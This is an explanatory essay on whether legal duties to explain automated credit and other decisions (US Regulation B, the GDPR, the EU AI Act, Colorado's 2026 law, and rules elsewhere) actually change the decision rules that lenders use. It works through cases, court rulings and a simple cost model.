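# Whether explanation requirements for AI decisions change how the systems decide

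## What explanation requirements are and what they are meant to achieve

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to tell someone how an automated system decides, or why it decided a case as it did. Lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s. The European Union included such duties in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, and in its AI Act of 2024.

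The people who drafted and defended explanation requirements had different aims. Some expected that lenders who had to give reasons would look for better ones. Others held that an institution owes a person an explanation of why it turned her down, whatever it does afterwards. If lenders who must give reasons went on refusing exactly the same people, that would be evidence against the first view, but it would not count against the second in the same way.

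### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for $10,000 to repair her roof. The bank's software feeds her income, debts, time in her current job and postcode into a statistical model, which estimates an 87 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank automatically approves loans at 90 per cent or above and refuses them below 85. A loan officer reviews the applications in between, and refuses hers.

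The *decision rule* is the whole path from her data to that "no", made up of the model, both cut-offs and the officer's step. The term needs to be broad because a bank can change whom it lends to without changing the model, by moving a cut-off or telling its officers to be stricter. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. It may well have bought the model from somebody else.

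The bank can tell her different things before and after its decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made this distinction in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), using the similar example of an automated credit score. Before she applies, the bank can give only an *ex ante explanation*, which describes how the system decides in general, including the kinds of data it uses, what the score is for and how a low score affects the interest rate. After the refusal, it can give an *ex post explanation*, which describes why the system reached this decision, including her score, the items in her file that entered into it and the weight of each. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception when the model is simple and the bank discloses it in full, since she can then work out her own result in advance.

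Writers on regulation also use "ex ante" to describe rules that apply before anyone trains or releases a model, such as a compulsory impact assessment. From here on, *ex ante* always means before the decision on a given person, and rules of the other kind are called checks before release.

An explanation can come from the model itself or from a procedure applied to it afterwards. An *inherently interpretable model* is simple or constrained enough that people can read its own workings as the explanation. A familiar example in lending is a points table, where a clerk adds up points for steady employment, low debt and so on. Many models are too large for anyone to read this way, so the bank needs a *post hoc explanation method*, a separate procedure that summarises the finished model's behaviour without changing the model. One such procedure trains a small model to imitate the large one. Edwards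 and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), call the result a "model-of-a-model". "Post hoc" is easy to confuse with "ex post", which means that the decision has already been made. A post hoc method only requires that the model already exists, so a bank can use one to write the general leaflet it hands out before anyone applies.

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that produced the decision. Suppose the woman's postcode lowered her estimate by four points and her short time in the job lowered it by one. A letter that cites only her time in the job is unfaithful, even though she did recently change jobs, because a longer record would have raised her estimate only to 88, still too low for automatic approval. The bank could send such a letter without anyone lying if it took the explanation from a small model that imitates the large one. The small model can agree with the large one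 on nearly every applicant and still be wrong about her.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant that it would have lent to her if she had owed $3,000 less. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation for decisions under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Such an explanation can be true and still omit another factor that affected the decision, such as the applicant's postcode.

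### What the duties are for

Lawmakers and scholars have offered at least six reasons for explanation requirements. These reasons differ in what would have to happen at the bank for the requirements to achieve their intended effect.

| Aim | What success looks like | Must the decision rule change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring bad decision rules | The bank drops, or never adopts, a factor it would not want to name | Yes, compared with the rule it would otherwise have used |
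| Exposing errors | Someone finds a wrong entry in a file, or a fault in the rule | Not for a wrong entry; yes for a faulty rule |
| Enabling contestation | The applicant can challenge the refusal on relevant grounds | No, though her own outcome may |
| Helping people improve their chances | She learns what to change, changes it and gets the loan | No; it has to stay roughly as it was |
| Guiding deployers | Staff know when to trust the model and when to overrule it | Yes, if they act on what they learn; the model need not |
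| Respect for the person | She can understand the power the bank has over her, and answer it | No |

Giving reasons can change a decision without changing the rule used to make it. In a 1976 report held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the US Senate's banking committee noted that some creditors already gave reasons voluntarily. Applicants often responded by correcting or completing their files, and the creditor, applying the same rule, then made a profitable loan it would otherwise have refused.

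*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) describes an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by averaging each person's yearly income across fortnights, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could dispute their notices without knowing any details of their own case. But correcting a notice fixes only that notice, and the agency will keep sending mistaken ones until it abandons the averaging.

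*Contestation* means challenging a decision as wrong and asking the institution to change it. Representative Leonor Sullivan, whose views appear in the same Ford Library file, wanted creditors to give reasons so that applicants could tell whether a refusal rested on their creditworthiness. She thought this would also prevent needless lawsuits. An explanation can thus serve contestation by persuading someone not to challenge a decision. Sullivan's amendment failed in the House committee on an 18–18 tie.

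Helping people improve their chances is the one aim that a changing rule can defeat. If the bank tells the woman to pay down $3,000 and then reweights its model while she is saving, she has followed good advice without improving her chances. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a post from Cardiff University, describes this interest as a need to plan. A future student, for example, needs to know that mathematics grades count before she chooses how to spend her school years. The usual objection, which the post concedes has some force, is that people will game a rule they understand. Vredenburgh answers that explanations should tell people what causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, rather than list the proxies a system measures. This works only where the rule rewards those causes. An applicant whose postcode counts against her gains nothing from becoming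 a safer borrower at the same address, unless the model detects the change in some other way.

Explanations for deployers go to people inside the organisation. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives the example of SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on the risks of their models. It recommended "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent teams with enough influence to force changes. O'Shaughnessy argues that a set of imperfect explanation methods is better suited to this purpose than to proving compliance with a precise rule. The loan officer also works for a deployer. If she learns that the model underrates people who have just changed jobs, and starts approving them, she changes the bank's decision rule without changing the model.

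### The deterrence argument of 1976

The claim that a duty to explain will change decisions can be traced to American credit law. In 1974, Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, enacted on 23 March that year, extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to be told why. That right led to today's *adverse action notice*, in which US lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms.

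In its report in the Ford Library file, the Senate committee calls the duty to explain decisions a "strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, because discrimination would be effectively discouraged "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The committee adds that a creditor who knows he may have to explain a decision is "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds". That March, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare similarly told the White House that creditors who must explain their standards will have an incentive to use relevant ones.

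O'Shaughnessy (2023) quotes the sentence without the word "only", which makes it read as though explaining were enough to discourage discrimination. The committee wrote that explaining was necessary, and it was describing a duty that accompanied a *substantive rule*, a law that limits which decisions or decision rules an organisation may use. The 1976 act also let the Attorney General sue creditors and raised the ceiling on punitive damages in class actions from $100,000 to $500,000, or 1 per cent of the creditor's net worth if that was less. So even a sharp fall in discrimination after 1976 would not show what the reasons requirement did by itself.

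The duty to give reasons can affect a creditor's standards before any applicant reads a letter, because the creditor drafts them knowing that it may later have to disclose them. This is why the committee could be flexible about the letters. Some witnesses wanted written reasons in every case, arguing that full documentation would help enforcement. Creditors complained of the cost, and the committee compromised by letting them either send reasons automatically or tell applicants of their right to ask. A short checklist was enough, and one of the sample letters in the report has boxes for reasons such as length of employment, time in residence and too many other credit obligations.

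Those boxes are also the weakest part of the argument. A creditor who refused someone for her religion could tick "time in residence", and the duty to explain would not deter him unless somebody compared the letter with his files. Deterrence requires that explanations be faithful, or at least that unfaithful ones have a fair chance of being exposed. The committee seems to have recognized part of this problem, since the bill made clear that it did not shield a creditor's standards from discovery in court.

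The committee cited creditors' experience to support its point about corrected files, but it offered only its own conviction about deterrence. There is little later testimony. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer of one creditor who said that the duty makes developers ask, when they choose variables, whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. This is exactly the 1976 mechanism, and it concerns the decision rule itself, but the account comes from one interested party and doesn't show how often developers reject a variable for this reason. O'Shaughnessy also reports analysts who find the notices of little practical use to consumers. Even if they are right, the duty to send notices may still deter creditors from using bad variables.

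### An explanation owed whatever the system does

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh takes up her question and makes a case for explanation that holds even if the model rated every teacher correctly.

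The argument starts from an account of rights. A right limits what decision-makers may do, and the limit is justified when it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects that interest better than the alternatives would, and imposes burdens that everyone affected can reasonably accept. Vredenburgh calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to present their interests and values to those who make the rules, plan their conduct under the rules, and hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that a person cannot realistically avoid. The case is non-instrumental only in a limited sense, because explanation is still a means. Its purpose is to enable the woman to act on her own behalf, and better lending by the bank would be a side effect.

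One objection to explanation requirements is that evidence of wrongdoing might work as well with less burden. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him without explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and that was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies by imagining people in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most people who are told that a test score or a credit score counted against them cannot judge whether it should have unless they know what the score stands in for and why the employer thinks it relevant.

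Vredenburgh holds that an organisation may keep using a complex algorithm for its predictive benefits while explaining its decisions by simpler, high-level rules, with free experts to help people use them. But where stakes are high and a process hands out harms or entitlements, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to conform to the rules. Vredenburgh cites credit in US law as an example of a good treated as an entitlement, so the bank with the roof-loan applicant could be violating that right.

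Under this argument, the bank may keep its complex model only to the extent that the simple rule closely matches it in cases like the woman's. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. If the woman follows the simple rule and stays longer in her job, but the model is lowering her score because of her postcode, she has lost a year. How closely the rule matches the model is a technical question that the moral argument cannot settle.

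Other philosophers defend a similar duty on different grounds, or deny it. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must exercise power in a way that people can widely know and challenge, which opaque computational systems may make impossible. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They grant that explanations can serve important functions, but find the general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The first two objections apply directly to the second and third of Vredenburgh's conditions. Neither would count against a narrower duty that a legislature adopted because it deters discrimination.

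### The early dispute over the GDPR

Much of the scholarly debate began with a disagreement about what European law had established. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They expected this to affect how algorithms are engineered. They argued that people can explain an algorithm only if they can articulate and understand the trained model, and warned that the regulation could force a complete overhaul of standard techniques.

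Wachter and colleagues based their answer on the text. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them, it guarantees human intervention and the chance to express one's view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had included a right to an explanation, and its absence from the final articles looked deliberate. Articles 13 to 15 require only "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues read this as covering how the system works in general, and called it a "right to be informed". On this reading, the bank owes the woman its leaflet but not an explanation of why it refused her. Because a loan officer took the final step, the bank could also have argued that Article 22 did not apply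 to her case.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought both sides had departed from the text of the GDPR. They wrote that no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, but that the right is not illusory, and they located it in Articles 13 to 15. The disagreement lasted for years. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) assumed the right exists, while *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) denied that the GDPR contains a general one. The dispute is now mostly over, since Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain individual decisions. With that article, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European right "now has content".

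Edwards and Veale had asked instead whether such a right would do people much good, a question the new legislation does not answer. They feared a "transparency fallacy", arguing that the history of finance and credit shows that rights to transparency do not necessarily bring substantive justice or effective remedies. They also saw a mismatch, because data protection law gives rights to individuals while algorithms typically do harm through the way they sort groups. They put more hope in building better systems from the start, and in regulators and civil society organisations with the power to examine a system as a whole. The woman with the leaking roof might receive a letter accurately stating that her postcode lowered her score by four points. She would still not know how many of her neighbours had received the same letter, or whether people in her postcode repay their loans as reliably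 as anyone else.

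## What current laws require to be explained

What the bank must tell the woman with the leaking roof depends on where she lives. In Denver, it would have to give her the principal reasons for the refusal. In Vienna, she could ask how it turned her data into a score. In Sydney, from 10 December 2026, its privacy policy would have to mention that software helps to make such decisions, but that duty would not entitle her to an explanation of her own case. Some laws also restrict the decision itself, for example by forbidding lenders to use certain data.

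### The GDPR after two rulings on credit scores

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about its automated decisions and the logic behind them around the time it obtains their data. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, including after a refusal. These duties clearly apply only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so a company that can attribute the decision to someone else may avoid them.

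A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The German court had found that banks refused applicants with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that on a narrower reading, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not have the information.

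Under the ruling, once a score counts as a decision, SCHUFA needs legal grounds for producing it and must also explain it. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. An agency may produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An authorising law must require suitable statistical methods, measures to keep errors low, and safeguards against discriminatory effects.

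German law, as quoted by the CJEU, also barred lenders from using a score calculated exclusively from address data, and required them to notify people in advance if a score used address data at all. This would not have removed the postcode from the roof-loan model, because that model also used income and debts. The German court doubted whether the provision was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left the German court to check this.

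The woman with the leaking roof could use the ruling to answer the objection that a loan officer made the final decision. But she would have to show that the officer relied heavily on her score, and that the ruling's reasoning about a separate credit agency also applies to a bank that calculates its own scores.

The second case concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor, had rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the judgment, the information she received made her look like a very good credit risk, so it did not explain the refusal.

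An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed solving the problem with much fuller disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet would give her the data it held on her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against other results.

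The CJEU took a different approach on 27 February 2025, when it held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Selbst and Powles had located the right there in 2017. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", not a plausible alternative. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain it in a way ordinary people can follow, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

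*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, suggests that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation can leave out factors that mattered, so it is in tension with another part of the ruling, which requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used.

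Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the system to check whether it is faithful.

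The judges said the right's main purpose is to let people give their view and contest the decision. They did not tell Dun & Bradstreet to score the customer differently. Any pressure to change the scoring method has to come from how she uses the explanation or from other GDPR rules.

### European rules for credit and high-risk AI

Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers every creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so an applicant no longer needs to show that software alone decided her case. She can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her without delay and, if it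 used automated processing, must also tell her that it did so, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the outcome.

The same article limits the assessment. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. They may not use the GDPR's special categories of data (such as health or ethnic origin), take information from social networks, or rely exclusively on credit history. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The EU directive also has a separate article on non-discrimination.

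Because of these limits, an explanation can reveal that a bank used information it may not be allowed to use. For example, a bank could argue that a postcode is information about somebody's financial and economic circumstances, but if it explains its logic honestly, it will have to make that argument to an applicant, and perhaps later to a court.

Because this is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states must adopt the national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them by 20 November 2026. On 22 November 2026, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries. An applicant's rights in practice may therefore depend for some time on how her country implements the directive.

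The AI Act covers credit and other uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment and education. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to supply instructions for use. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask even if a human made the final decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it may add little in consumer credit.

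An amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have applied since August 2026. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until those rules apply.

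The Act does not list factors that a lender must leave out of a credit score. Besides the two explanation duties, it sets requirements on risk management, training data and human oversight, most of which are checks made before release. These requirements could well change a decision rule, but it would then be hard to attribute the change to the explanation duties.

### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

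Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. These rules apply whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. The lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. But the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason without elaboration. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

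Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulation and the purposes of the statute require the reasons in an adverse action notice to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They also show that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can disagree. Suppose an applicant has heavy borrowings and an old default, either of which would have led the model to refuse him, and the lender's letter mentions only the borrowings. One test keeps the borrowings and removes the other factors. The letter looks faithful on this test because the model still refuses him. Another test removes the borrowings and checks whether refusal becomes less likely. It doesn't, because the default is still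 there, so the letter looks unfaithful. Regulation B's commentary lets lenders choose among methods of selecting reasons, which gives them considerable discretion in cases like this.

From 2022 to 2025, federal guidance went further and made the duty to explain a limit on which models lenders could use. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular stating that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the sample form when none of those listed was the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but the regulation's wording did not change, and it contains no exception for models that are hard to explain.

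In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately excluded a protected group and the lender had no sufficient business justification. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or other protected characteristics, and they still have to send notices.

If the woman's letter names her postcode, she receives the same explanation as before the change but can do less with it. Previously, she could have used the letter to start a case arguing that the postcode factor shut out Black applicants at a higher rate, whatever the bank had intended. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show something closer to deliberate use of postcode as a stand-in for race.

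### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado is the clearest case of a legislature choosing explanation requirements over substantive rules. Its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one passed by a US state, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before anyone had enforced these duties, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces them with requirements for notice, explanation, correction and human review. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, jobs, housing and education.

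Under the new procedure, a deployer must give notice that it uses an automated system to influence a decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can have factual errors corrected, but not scores, predictions or opinions. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

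None of these steps requires the deployer to tell her why it decided against her. The 2024 law had required the principal reasons for an adverse decision, so Colorado weakened the explanation requirement when it removed the duty of care. The attorney general must issue rules on what these disclosures contain by 1 January 2027, and those rules could restore some of the lost detail.

The bill gives its fuller explanation only to the human reviewer, who must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also have training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the output. Review could change outcomes for people who ask for it, but it would change the decision rule more broadly only if the deployer learned from the reversals.

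Federal law still requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. They can use the federal notice to comply with Colorado law if it also includes what Colorado requires. Rejected loan applicants in Denver will therefore learn the principal reasons, while rejected job applicants may learn only that software played a part.

Supporters of the replacement objected mainly to the burden of the old law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's account, reports extensive opposition from industry. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 law, and he set up a working group to revise it. Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to block the law, and the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. The court's order also covers the replacement, so enforcement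 could begin later than January. The legislature passed the replacement in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

Supporters can also point out that discrimination remains illegal. The new law keeps Colorado's existing anti-discrimination statutes, under which people can sue both developers and deployers, and complying with the notice rules is no defence to a discrimination claim. The law also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party.

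The case against the replacement is that these statutes work only after somebody suspects discrimination. An impact assessment requires the deployer to check its own results by group before anyone complains, whereas the new rights belong to individuals who each see only their own file. Edwards and Veale made this criticism of the GDPR's individual rights in 2017. It applies more strongly in Colorado, because a notice without reasons gives a rejected applicant very little basis for suspecting discrimination. She also cannot sue over a breach of the notice rules. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

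Supporters of Colorado's new law are right that it does not legalise discrimination by algorithm. However, it no longer requires deployers to look for such discrimination, as the old law did, and a better-written notice cannot replace that search.

### California, Australia and South Korea

California's rules on automated decisions bind businesses from 1 January 2027. They apply to significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and lending, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must give notice beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic and the outcome for that person. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules would not cover the roof loan if a loan officer had real power to depart from the score.

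Australia's duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, requires only advance disclosure. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires more. Operators of "high-impact" systems, which include those used for loan screening, must be able to explain a result and the main criteria behind it as far as technically possible. They must also have risk management plans and human supervision.

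### Which duties come with a limit on the decision

| Law | Who explains, and to whom | What | When | Does the law also limit the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Organisation in charge of the data, to the person | The logic involved; the procedure actually applied | Around collection of the data, and later on request | Yes: bans solely automated decisions, with three exceptions |
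| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender, to applicant | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | On request; notice of rights on refusal | Yes: restricts the data and bars loans unlikely to be repaid |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer, to deployer | How to interpret and use the output | Before use, from December 2027 | Not directly; comes with checks before release |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request after the decision; start date unclear | Not directly; comes with checks before release |
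| Regulation B (US) | Lender, to applicant | Principal reasons | Normally within 30 days, or on request | Yes: bans discrimination, but without the effects test since 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer, to affected person | The system's role; data types and sources on request | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | No; older discrimination law still applies |
| California's rules | Business, to consumer | Logic and outcome | Before use, and on request | No, but people can often opt out |
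| Australia's privacy law | Organisation, to the public | Kinds of decisions and data | In its privacy policy | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operator, to affected person | The result and its main criteria | After the decision, where feasible | Not directly; requires risk management and supervision |

The GDPR and the two credit laws require explanations and also limit the decisions themselves. The explanation duties in Colorado, California and Australia include no such limit, although general discrimination law still applies. The AI Act and South Korea's law fall in between, because they regulate how companies build and supervise a system more than whom it may turn down.

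This makes it hard to isolate the effect of explanation under the European credit rules. A lender that drops a factor after November 2026 may have disliked explaining it, or may have concluded that the directive no longer allowed it. The duties in Colorado, California and Australia will provide clearer evidence, but they have not yet taken effect. For now, the change to Regulation B may be the most informative, because the CFPB removed part of the substantive rule and kept the notices. If lenders start using factors they had avoided, even though they must still name those factors to the people they refuse, the effects test was probably what had deterred them.

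## When describing a decision rule can change it

A lender can name a factor in every refusal letter and still keep using it. Whether the lender does so depends on who reads the letters and what those readers can do about them. With a little notation, we can state when a duty to explain will change a decision rule.

### The rule and its explanation

A decision rule f takes a person's data and returns an outcome such as "approve" or "refuse". The lender can choose among many decision rules, limited by its data, its staff and any substantive rules that apply. V(f) is the value of a decision rule to the lender, which for a bank is mostly expected profit. With no duty to explain, the lender picks the available rule with the highest V(f).

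E(f) denotes the explanation of f. An ex post explanation also depends on the person it is about, but the argument is the same as for an ex ante explanation.

A duty to publish E(f) does not take any rule away from the lender. If publishing costs nothing, or costs the same whichever rule the lender uses, the rule that was most valuable before the duty is still the most valuable after it. The lender describes its preferred rule accurately and keeps it. Anyone who expects an explanation requirement to change decisions has to say why this would not happen, and there are two main possibilities:

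- **(a)** The law forbids some explanations. Any rule with a forbidden explanation drops out, so the lender has fewer rules to choose from.
- **(b)** Somebody reacts to the explanation in a way that makes the rule costly. Call this cost C(E(f)).

The lender then considers only the rules whose explanations the law allows, and picks the one with the highest value of

V(f) − C(E(f)).

Explanations also cost money to prepare. If a complicated rule is more expensive to explain than a simple one, the extra expense counts against the complicated rule like any other running cost.

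A law can have effect (a) without listing any banned explanations. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they could not use algorithms that prevented them from giving specific reasons, and this excluded every rule that had no adequate explanation. A firm can also impose such a limit on itself. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a marketing paper, looks for the most profitable way to choose customers to target, but only among policies the firm can explain. The firm needs an explanation because a sales representative cannot simply tell an excluded customer that leaving her out maximised profit.

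The reactions in (b) may come from applicants, courts, newspapers, competitors or the lender's own staff, even if the rule doesn't deserve them. According to *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), fully disclosing a car insurance pricing model could let competitors exploit it without paying to develop it. An insurer that expects this has a reason to avoid even a good model.

### A lender that looks at where people shop

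Suppose a lender has two rules. The complex rule uses data on where applicants shop and earns $100,000 per 1,000 applicants. The simpler rule leaves out that data and earns $94,000. The lender uses the complex one.

A new law then requires the lender to give refused applicants its main reasons, and some of them learn that one reason was that they shop at places whose customers often default. The lender loses $200,000 if anyone successfully challenges its use of this reason, but nobody has grounds to challenge the simpler rule.

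| Notice | Chance of a successful challenge, per 1,000 applicants | Complex rule earns | Simpler rule earns | Lender uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100,000 | $94,000 | Complex rule |
| Names shopping data | 2% | $96,000 | $94,000 | Complex rule |
| Names shopping data | 5% | $90,000 | $94,000 | Simpler rule |
| Says only "information on file" | 0% | $100,000 | $94,000 | Complex rule |

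The lender switches from the complex rule to the simpler one once the chance of a successful challenge passes 3 per cent, because 3 per cent of $200,000 is the $6,000 that separates the two rules. Below that point, it keeps the complex rule and accepts the cost of an occasional challenge. After the switch, some people whom the complex rule would have refused get loans, and some whom it would have approved may be refused.

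In the last row, the effect disappears because the letter reads the same under either rule. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) warned of this danger in *Get Your Act Together*, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They feared the Act might permit poor automated decisions as long as people received some explanation, even one they could not use to challenge the outcome.

The example assumes that without a notice nobody would find out about the shopping data. If leaks and news stories had already created a 4 per cent chance of a successful challenge, the lender would have switched before the law took effect, and the notice would not have caused the switch. Only the increase in the chance of a challenge counts as an effect of the explanation.

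If no substantive rule limits the use of shopping data, a refused applicant cannot win in court by objecting to it, so the $200,000 cost must come from angry customers or bad publicity. If such a rule does create the cost, the notice works by making the rule easier to enforce, and the rule and the notice together cause the resulting change.

The lender's size also matters. A lender with 100,000 applicants earns an extra $600,000 from the complex rule. If it is certain to lose a single challenge, at a fixed cost of $200,000, it will still keep the rule unless losing also forces it to stop using it.

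### How American Express dropped shopping patterns

Something similar happened at American Express during the 2008 financial crisis. That October, Kevin Johnson, who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta, received a letter cutting his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One stated reason, he told ABC News in *Some Credit Card Companies Financially Profiling Customers*, was that other customers who had used their cards where he recently shopped had a poor repayment history. The company would not tell him which shops it meant. Johnson took the story to his local newspaper and to national television.

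Two days after the broadcast, American Express announced that it would stop using information about where customers shop. According to ABC News (2009), the company acknowledged that it decided this after the programme, and said it stopped because the practice was "confusing to card members".

This is unusually direct evidence for (b), since the company removed a factor from its model within days of a public reaction to its stated reason. It is harder to say how many decisions changed. American Express said it had never cut a limit solely because of shopping, and it went on using other contested data, such as the customer's type of mortgage lender. The news reports also don't establish that the company gave this reason because the law required it to, although Regulation B's notice rules do cover some cuts to existing credit. The letters had been going out for months before one determined customer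 and a television programme produced the reaction.

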